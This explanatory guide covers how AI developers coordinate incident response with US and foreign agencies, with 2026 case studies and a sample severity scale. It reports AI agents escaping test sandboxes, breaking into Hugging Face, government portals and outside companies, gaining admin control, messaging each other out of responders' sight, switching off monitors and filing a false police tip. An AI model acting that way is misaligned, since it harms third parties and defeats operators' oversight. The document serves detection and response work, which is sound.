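# Coordinating AI Incident Response with Government Agencies

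## What counts as an AI incident and what each government agency does

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, comes under attack, or acts outside the limits its operator set. Responding to one means containing it, repairing the damage and working out what happened. Companies do most of this work, both the source developer (whose AI system caused the incident) and the affected parties (the outside organisations whose systems, data or services it touched). Government agencies have resources that companies lack, including investigative powers, intelligence on foreign attackers and reports from many victims. In the United States, the main civilian contact for cyber matters is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

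Agencies divide the work by the kind of event, and an AI incident can be several kinds at once. In 2026 a model that the developer Anthropic was evaluating published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. A security vendor and 14 other systems installed it, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga. For the owners of those systems this was a breach, which CISA could help them clean up. Running hostile code on somebody else's computer is also a possible crime, which the FBI could investigate. For Anthropic it was a failed test, because the test machines had a live internet connection while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Neither CISA nor the FBI specialises in working out why a model would publish such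 a package.

### Four kinds of event

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no enforcement powers, held a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at the workshop, proposed sorting incidents by whether the AI is the object or the subject of the event.

One kind of AI incident is an attack on an AI system. An intruder might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or poison its training data. Incident responders know this kind best because it resembles other break-ins.

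An outsider can misuse an AI model without breaking into the developer's computers or causing the model to malfunction. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state that runs offensive cyber operations through several accounts with an AI provider. The operations harm third parties, but the provider may be the only one able to see the pattern across the accounts.

In a control incident, an AI agent (a system that carries out actions by itself towards a goal) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. No hostile person is involved. The PyPI package is an example. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, engineers might discover after a week of testing that a supposedly sealed environment had an open internet connection all along, which the agent never used.

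Raunak and Cihon grouped misuse and malfunction together, with no separate category for control incidents. This broad class includes invented facts, flattery that feeds a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. NIST has kept that broad division in its plans. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering a Part A of its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61, for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B for misuse and malfunction. Control incidents got their own document sooner.

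### The official definitions

That document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA released on October 16, 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) is responsible for signals intelligence and for securing the government's most sensitive systems. NIST's contribution came from its AI centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until 2026.

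In these names, "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence at any level of ability. An executive order of September 29, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Its definition clause, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. An "SI control incident" is therefore a control incident involving any sort of AI agent.

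NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These must serve either to define the task or to keep the agent under human oversight. They may be implicit, so breaking an unwritten rule can count. The definition does not require harm outside the company, so an agent that disables its own monitoring inside a closed laboratory can cause a control incident. The press release by NSA (2026) is misleading on this point because it describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent.

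The older definition, of a cybersecurity incident, is in federal statute at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(2). It covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system, or that violates the law, security policies or procedures, or acceptable use policies. It includes imminent dangers and violations as well as actual ones.

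NIST, NSA and CISA explain in a footnote that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as the PyPI package was. Theft of a model's weights by an outside hacker is only a cybersecurity incident. TechRadar's article also mentions a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The AI was the source of that message, but the target was not a computer system. The agencies' examples of control incidents outside the cyber domain include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised operation of physical machinery.

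The categories overlap more than the footnote suggests. An agent that breaks its operator's security policy arguably meets the second half of the statutory definition even if every system stays intact. Because the statute counts imminent threats as incidents, an event that the Key Practices class as a near-miss could legally be a cybersecurity incident. A developer that has applied one label still has to check the other definition.

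In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides a command in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent carries it out as though it came from its operator. NIST, NSA and CISA do not consider the resulting actions "uninstructed", because an adversary directed them. They apply the same reasoning to a model into which someone has deliberately built a backdoor. Neither counts as the primary cause of a control incident. This follows from the source/target distinction, since the source is a person and the AI system is the target, and ordinary cybersecurity practice already covers such attacks. Raunak and Cihon accordingly list prompt injection among attacks on AI.

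The excluded cases fall into another category, but any duty to report them still applies. TechRadar's contributor calls the exclusion a blind spot, and a company that loses data to an agent does suffer the same loss whoever gave the order. The harder problem is that a developer may not know in the first hours whether its agent acted on a planted command, and finding out can require closely reading everything the agent took in.

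### Status and audience of the Key Practices

The Key Practices are ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but added that companies deploying such agents may find them useful too. CISA described the intended audience more narrowly, as those who work in particular with unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

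That audience does not include affected parties, which is the stronger of TechRadar's two complaints. None of the outside organisations on TechRadar's list of 2026 cases was training or evaluating an agent when the incident affected it. The Key Practices ask developers to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised, but give those parties no instructions.

The document grew out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which asked NIST to add AI to existing incident-response doctrine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the later steps: the May workshop, CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely, and comments from Task Group 8, the part of NIST's consortium that works on monitoring and containing agents. The practices are voluntary but may still be used in court. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, who advise on such matters,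 write in the National Law Review that they expect the practices to become the benchmark for whether a developer behaved reasonably. No ruling yet supports this forecast, but contracts and disputes have long referred to NIST's voluntary cybersecurity guidance.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People in this field often call any contact with government "reporting", which hides legally important differences. At the May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, separated three activities in its slides, available from NIST as *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

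Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, whether or not an incident has occurred. For example, a developer might tell its competitors about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards. Incident reporting is formal, one-way notification of a designated authority that a qualifying incident has happened, usually by a company to a regulator and within a fixed time. Incident response is the work of containing the event and recovering from it in real time, while the company's teams and the affected parties exchange information.

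The Forum drew three warnings from this. Governments should not design sharing schemes in which an informal exchange accidentally triggers a reporting duty, set deadlines too short for proper analysis, or assume that compulsory reports give anyone the ability to respond. The Forum's member companies would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in the first two warnings. The third holds whether or not one supports compulsory reporting, because a regulator that learns of a runaway agent within a day still needs someone who can stop it.

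Incident response, information sharing and mandatory reporting can overlap in a single phone call. A developer that calls CISA for help is taking part in a response, may be giving it information useful to other companies, and may or may not have met a legal duty to report.

### Who does what in the US government

The US government's framework for cyber incidents is the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016, which is based on a presidential directive, PPD-41. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) gives the fullest recent account of the roles, but it is a draft for public comment, not a final government position. Like the directive, it divides the work into four "lines of effort".

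| Line of effort | Who leads | What the work is |
|---|---|---|
| Asset response | CISA | Technical help to protect systems and limit damage; finding others with the same weakness |
| Threat response | Department of Justice and FBI | Investigation, evidence, attribution, disruption of those responsible |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analysis of threats; sharing of intelligence with responders |
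| Affected entity response | The affected company itself | Keeping the business running, legal duties, liability, communications |

For asset response, CISA can draw on the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its voluntary partnership with companies and other governments, and can bring in firms that are not members. The plan applies to events at Level 2 or above on a national severity scale. At Level 3 and above, an event is a "significant cyber incident", and the lead agencies may form a joint coordination group. Outsiders join that group only in limited circumstances.

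NSA leads none of the four lines. Under the draft, it passes threat reports and advice to defence contractors, and its parent department, the Pentagon, supports CISA on request. The draft assigns no role to CAISSI. Its role comes from the Key Practices, which ask developers to meet their legal duties towards CISA and law enforcement, and then to voluntarily send AI-specific information to CAISSI and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. CAISSI and the NSA center want to know which unsanctioned actions the agent took and why, while CISA and the FBI need to know which systems it got into.

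The plan only partly fits AI incidents. It covers only the cyber component of an event, so the false police tip would have no lead agency. It also assumes a victim and an attacker. The owner of a compromised system is clearly the affected entity, but the source developer is neither a victim in the usual sense nor a criminal group the FBI would disrupt. The developer holds most of the evidence and responders need its help, but its own conduct may also be investigated.

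### What CISA can require of a company

CISA can require very little from most private companies. The plan is voluntary for everyone outside the federal government. CISA gives companies technical help on request, but a private company leads and pays for its own response. CISA's emergency directives bind federal civilian agencies. The plan gives CISA no power to make an AI developer hand over its logs, shut down a model or delay a restart.

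MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) explains that federal civilian agencies must report cyber incidents, while CISA only encourages other organisations to do so. The new form that CISA introduced on November 9 did not change this. A mandatory reporting rule is planned under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), but as of November 11, 2026 it was still under White House review, and it was not known which companies it would cover. Despite its limited powers, CISA plans to lead national coordination to secure new technologies, including AI, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026).

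Other agencies can require the disclosure of information in cases where CISA cannot. The FBI, working with prosecutors, can obtain warrants and subpoenas in a criminal investigation, and regulators of particular industries have their own reporting rules.

### Counterparts abroad

In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the cybersecurity agency ENISA supports member states' response teams. In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, handles serious cyber incidents, and the AI Security Institute tests frontier models. In Australia, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, takes reports of cyber incidents and helps those affected. The British and Australian cyber agencies joined those of the United States, Canada and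 New Zealand in issuing security guidance on AI agents, which *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported on May 1, more than five months before the Key Practices appeared.

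## How governments learned of the AI incidents of 2026

In the best-documented control incidents of 2026, public bodies learned what had happened from the companies involved. Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health insurance scheme, did not notice an OpenAI agent in its statistics portal until OpenAI emailed it 83 days later. The Philadelphia police did not know that an Anthropic model had sent them a false murder tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, Hugging Face went to law enforcement at least four days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

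Delays like these have different causes. A developer may not have detected the problem, or it may have seen odd behaviour without connecting it to damage outside the company. It may also know what happened and still be deciding whom to tell. Better monitoring shortens delays in detection, but it doesn't help when a company knows about an incident and waits four weeks to report it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

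In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some safeguards but meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents looking for the answers to their test got onto the public internet starting July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model and said the company had already reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not say when or to which agencies. The earliest known notice to government therefore came from the victim and concerned an unidentified attacker. When OpenAI came forward on July 21, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw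 its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. On July 20, OpenAI also told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably involved.

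The attribution depended on this exchange, because OpenAI's alert of July 19 showed only an internal problem. Fortune (2026) likewise reported on August 6 that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face went public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the first contact to July 16 instead of July 17, but the difference does not change how the incident was detected or attributed.

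OpenAI had warning signs well before July 19. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network. On-call staff traced this to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test need not stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and reported the flaw to its vendor, JFrog. It resumed cyber tests on July 7, and a day later the agents were on the internet again.

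Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* that the response team had missed that agents were leaving each other messages. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Otto (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that the company has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it.

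### What US agencies did about Hugging Face

OpenAI's contacts with government are harder to date than its contacts with Hugging Face. According to Business Standard, a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, and an unnamed source said it had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. If "learning of the breach" means the attribution, contact began around July 20. The spokesperson did not name any agency. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported on July 23 that the FBI had declined to comment.

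Neither company's statement mentions CISA, although "other government authorities" could include it. The statements also don't show whether CISA gave Hugging Face any help. Hugging Face mentioned outside forensic specialists. OpenAI named its outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research organisations and the affected companies as participants in its response, but named no government body.

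Congress seems to have relied on public sources. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The letter's footnotes cite only OpenAI's blog post and news articles. The two members were concerned that OpenAI had failed to detect the activity in real time. State attorneys general followed in August with a letter to OpenAI and, in Alabama's case, a subpoena.

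### The blocked requests for forensic help

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first submitted them to commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

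Hugging Face did not say which models had refused. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, a Tom's Hardware article based largely on Wall Street Journal reporting, identified them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. After the attack was over, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a "trusted access program", which allows use of OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters.

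The blocked requests matter for government because the victim's forensic work helped establish whose agents were responsible. The House subcommittee's leaders noted in their letter that safeguards against misuse can also keep defenders from using the models. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but it did not argue for removing safeguards.

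### How far outsiders have checked OpenAI's account

Much of the chronology inside OpenAI comes only from the company's own account. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. METR counted 1,206 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and found that over 700 had taken part in the attack. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between July 7 and 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the alert of June 27, the discovery of July 5 and everything OpenAI did after July 19, the events most relevant to whether OpenAI could have acted or told somebody sooner.

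Hugging Face's records support the dates of the attack itself. Its technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 attacker actions between July 9 and 13, including roughly two and a half days when the attacker was inside its infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so it is not a fully independent check.

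The accounts have not always agreed. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI's August report includes the route that Hugging Face had given. Business Standard's sources counted three OpenAI models in the attack, while OpenAI counts two. The third may be another internal model that, according to OpenAI, broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The accounts differ little on the delay between intrusion and notice, which was roughly ten days according to Tom's Hardware and nine by OpenAI's dates.

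### The Medicare portal

The best public record of how a government handled such a notice comes from Australia, where a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data, after trying another health agency without success.

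OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the breach by August 12, and the company emailed Services Australia at least 29 days later, at 2.42am on September 10. The email came 83 days after the breach, in both American and Australian time. TechRadar's opinion article gives 84 days because it counts from the American date of the breach, June 18, to the Australian date of the email.

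OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws. The company wrote that one of its models had found a "security vulnerability" and used it to read internal files. It reported no evidence that the model had seen patient-level records and offered a briefing. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the message until a routine check of the inbox almost 36 hours later.

The agency's security staff began validating the report on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the vulnerability the next day. The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email. The government was responsible for part of that delay. But OpenAI had reported an intrusion that had already happened through a channel meant for tips about possible weaknesses,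 and the agency at first handled it as "a potential vulnerability".

Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September. He said he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay, and his government set up a taskforce and a review. OpenAI published an apology and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary inquiry, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

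The officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the joint select committee on AI in Sydney on October 6. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported Kwon's explanation that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He called the response "not good enough" and said OpenAI had learned to give notice even when it has only partial information, and to use the right channels so that several parts of government hear of an incident. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

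OpenAI had some reason to establish the facts first, since its email could then offer some reassurance about patient records. But Services Australia could have used those weeks to fix the flaw and examine its own logs. TechRadar's contributor writes that companies typically keep such logs for 90 days. When the email arrived, an agency with that policy would have had about a week left before the relevant logs were deleted.

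Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and gives them regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He also said the company would support compulsory breach reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

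### OpenAI's notices to other organisations

Medicare's operator was one of many organisations to receive a notice from OpenAI. On September 25 the company announced that it had notified dozens of third parties about harmful or unexpected activity by its models and was sending notices on a rolling basis. Some of the affected websites belonged to governments and universities, partly because OpenAI often directs models doing research towards official sources. The US Departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected, according to newspaper reports cited by MeriTalk. By the Sydney hearing the total had passed 100 organisations worldwide.

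OpenAI sends a notice if a model may have bypassed security controls or impaired an online service, or if its misaligned behaviour (actions that its users did not intend) negatively affected a website. The company generally withholds the recipients' names and lets them decide whether to go public. This protects victims from embarrassment and copycat attacks, but it also prevents outsiders from working out how long each one waited. MeriTalk asked OpenAI for details of the organisations and incidents but got no response.

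The review behind these notices goes back to November 2025 and covers around 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on the review and has dedicated about 7,000 processors to it. At least in the Medicare case, then, the evidence already existed, and detection was delayed because nobody had examined it. OpenAI had also changed what it was looking for. It first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

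### Breaches during tests by an outside company

Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models. Irregular says it told the developers in late July.

Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. In one case, the test involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. Google confirmed the breaches on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. It told The Business Times that it had notified authorities, but gave neither a date nor the name of an agency (*Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*). Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said in a statement that Google had also made sure the three companies knew, but she didn't say when (Business Standard, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first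 known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

Google said it did not need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It said Gemini had stopped by itself in each case. Irregular has confirmed the breaches and the faulty test, but the claim that Gemini stopped by itself comes from Google. Even if true, it is a weak reason for silence, because Gemini had accessed three outside companies without authorisation before it stopped.

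Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three organisations had been breached in incidents dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic said it discovered the breaches through its own review of test transcripts, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. That is compatible with Irregular's statement that it alerted developers in late July, but the order of events is unclear. Neither account names a government agency that Anthropic told about these breaches. The company later reported a fourth incident.

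### The false police tip

The false tip was a smaller incident, and its dates are clearer. At 11.27pm on July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen somebody near the scene. The model was doing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

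Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and met them the following day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). It also informed the White House. The police found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, and they saw no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable. Anthropic described the incidents it had found as having "minimal real-world impact".

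### A misuse case for comparison

The authorities heard much sooner about a 2025 case in which the attackers were human. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic described a group it called GTG-1002 and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September, then spent roughly ten days investigating, closing accounts, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with authorities, which it did not name.

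Several differences may explain the speed. The attackers were using Anthropic's commercial service, which the company was already monitoring for abuse, so it could easily connect the activity to its own model. The difficult question was who controlled the accounts, which intelligence agencies can help answer. Reporting a foreign attacker is also less awkward for a company than reporting its own failed test. These dates again come only from the developer.

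### Where the time went

Durations in the table are in calendar days. "Notice" means the first notice from the source developer to an affected party or a government, unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Event | Developer's detection | Attribution to its model | Notice | Public disclosure | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13, 2026 | July 19 | July 20 | July 20; the victim had told law enforcement by July 16 | July 16 by the victim, July 21 by OpenAI | 8 days to detection, 1 to attribution, 0 to notice, 1 to OpenAI's disclosure |
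| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 (June 18 in the US) | By August 12 | By August 12 | September 10 | Late September | At most 54 days to detection, at least 29 more to notice; 83 in total |
| Other organisations (OpenAI) | Mostly not public | Not public | Not public | Dozens by September 25, over 100 by October 6 | September 25 | Unknown |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | By July 30 | By July 30 | Not public | July 30 | 91–120 days from the earliest breach to disclosure |
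| False police tip (Anthropic) | July 18 | September 28 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 at the earliest | 72 days to detection, 9 to notice; 81 in total |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Late July at the latest | Late July at the latest | Date not public | September 18 | At most 91 days to detection; 110–140 from event to disclosure |
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic; misuse) | Under way by mid-September 2025 | Mid-September | Mid-September | Within about 10 days of detection | November 2025 | About two months from detection to disclosure |

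A TechRadar contributor compares 72 days for the police tip with 84 days for the Medicare breach and four months for Google, but these periods end at different points. The 72 days end when Anthropic found the tip, the 84 days when OpenAI wrote to the victim, and the four months when Google confirmed the story to the press. The time from event to notice was almost the same for the police tip and the Medicare breach, and is unknown for Google.

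The two long delays had different causes. Anthropic took 72 days to find the police tip and nine to report it, so faster reporting would have told the police at most nine days sooner. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew for at least 29 of the 83 days. A requirement to give notice within, say, three days of discovery would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks, but Services Australia might still not have heard until mid-August.

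The Hugging Face incident was the only one in which attribution measurably delayed the developer. OpenAI needed a day and Hugging Face's help to connect its alert with the break-in. In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the developers found the events in records of their own models' activity, so they knew immediately whose model was involved. Affected parties don't have such records. On July 16, Hugging Face could describe its attacker in detail but could not identify it, so an agency that received only Hugging Face's report would have been looking for an unknown criminal.

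Server logs can show outsiders when an event took place, and an email's timestamp can show when notice arrived. The date of detection is harder to check because it usually comes from the developer alone. Any deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident would run from that date.

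## Preparing with agencies before an incident

In the Medicare case, OpenAI wrote to an address for tips about security flaws, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. A phone number exchanged beforehand could have removed that part of the delay. Much of what a developer needs from government in an emergency is likewise easier and faster to arrange before a crisis than during one.

The Key Practices cover organisational readiness mainly in Practice 2, where NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, run drills, open a channel for outside reports, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. Practice 1 is mostly technical but includes a written policy setting out the intended response to defined scenarios. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, leadership should also accept the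 risk before a training run or evaluation starts, after a structured assessment that can cover several runs. These steps prepare the developer's own staff, but arrangements with agencies need the agreement of both sides.

### Named contacts

A contact list should name people, not just departments. The developer should list the person who runs the response, someone who can explain what the model did, and a lawyer. Each needs a deputy with the same authority, because an incident may happen at a weekend when the main contact is unavailable. The agencies should also name contacts and deputies, and both sides should test the numbers from time to time.

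One way for a developer to build these relationships is to join JCDC, where its staff can get to know CISA's responders and those of other companies. CISA can bring non-members into a response, so a company can get help without joining. JCDC is set up for cyber defence, so it is a less obvious place to take something like the false police tip.

An agreement with CAISI would provide contacts who test frontier models and can interpret an AI agent's transcript. But CAISI can't take over CISA's work with victims or the FBI's investigations. Government testing could also create working relationships. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. However, the officials who run such tests may not be the ones who take calls during an incident.

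A developer can rely on its local FBI field office without any membership or agreement, but this makes most sense when a human attacker is involved. After a control incident, the FBI may be investigating the developer itself, so the company's lawyers will want to join the conversation, which slows it down. A developer of frontier models therefore has good reason to keep contacts at both CISA and CAISI, and to treat the FBI as an additional contact.

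### A channel outside the company's own systems

An out-of-band channel is a means of communication that doesn't depend on the systems under investigation, such as separate phones or a messaging service hosted elsewhere. Incident responders have long used them because an intruder may be reading the company's email. The same precaution makes sense with AI agents. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service and were leaving each other messages. If responders discuss a shutdown where an agent can read it, they may give the agent time to work around their plan.

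The simplest alternative is CISA's public phone line or email address, which any company can use without preparation. But the person who answers won't know the caller, and AI agents can send messages too. One has already filed a false report with a police force, and a TechRadar contributor lists US State Department forms among the things agents interacted with in 2026. The developer and the agency should agree on how to verify each other, for example by calling back on a number exchanged in person.

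### Staff cleared for classified briefings

Some warnings are based on classified intelligence, which an agency can share only with people who have a security clearance. The background check can take months, so a company can't count on getting a clearance during an incident. Clearances are most useful when a foreign state is trying to steal model weights or is misusing a model. They help less in a control incident, where most of the evidence is in the developer's own logs.

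A company can ask the agency for an unclassified version of the warning instead of seeking security clearances for more people. Its engineers can then act on the warning, but it may arrive later and with less detail. Clearing only one executive is a poor compromise because that person may be travelling, or may learn which system is at risk but be unable to tell the engineers who run it. A company that seeks clearances should include at least one person who can order technical changes, and should agree with the agency on what that person may pass on.

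### Agreements on confidential material

Transcripts of an AI agent's work can contain customers' data, stolen passwords and details of unreleased models. MeriTalk reported that participants in NIST's May workshop saw a conflict between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise companies to reconcile the need to preserve such records with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident.

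The agreement with an agency should settle which records the developer will hand over first, who may read them, and whether the agency may pass them to a regulator or another company. Both sides can use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share information. The Key Practices are labelled TLP:CLEAR, which allows unrestricted sharing, while TLP:RED limits information to the people who receive it directly. The labels are a convention and give no legal protection by themselves.

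Negotiating each disclosure separately gives a company more control but takes longer. An affected party's logs could reach their deletion date while lawyers are still negotiating a confidentiality agreement.

### A severity scale

A severity scale helps staff decide quickly whom to alert. NIST, NSA and CISA write that severity may depend on what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, but they leave common severity scores to future work. For now, each developer has to choose or write its own scale.

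CISA already scores cyber incidents. Under its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, as of January 2025, a federal agency that reported an incident would receive a tracking number and a risk rating within an hour. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets organisations try this kind of scoring, with categories such as functional impact and observed activity, and recommends tailoring the values to their own needs. A developer that borrows the method will find it easier to explain its score to CISA, but would have to add what the AI agent did and whether anyone instructed it.

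Scales based on harm have a different gap, which concerns near-misses. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* rates incidents from Negligible to Catastrophic in 13 categories of harm, and "Negligible" includes cases with no reported harm. That is reasonable for a database of past events, but a near-miss would receive the lowest rating in every category, even if only luck had prevented a disaster.

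The invented scale below gives up to three points for each of three factors. For a near-miss, the impact column uses the worst reasonably foreseeable impact.

| Points | Uninstructed action | Impact | Control over the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Stopped, with complete records |
| 1 | Broke a task limit | Inside the company and easy to reverse | Stopped, with gaps in the records |
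| 2 | Got round a security control | Reached an outside party, or badly damaged internal systems | Still running, in known places |
| 3 | Disabled monitoring or copied itself | Serious harm to outsiders | Still running, in unknown places |

If an event scores 0–2 points, the team records it and reviews it within a week. If it scores 3–5, the team alerts the incident lead within an hour, and the lead decides the same day whether to report it voluntarily. If it scores 6 or more, the lead calls the agencies immediately.

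| Invented event | Action | Impact | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "sealed" test environment had an open internet connection for a week. No agent used it, but the logs cover only four days. An agent could have reached outside companies. | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In a closed laboratory, an agent switched off its monitor for 40 minutes. Staff stopped it and reset one server. | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
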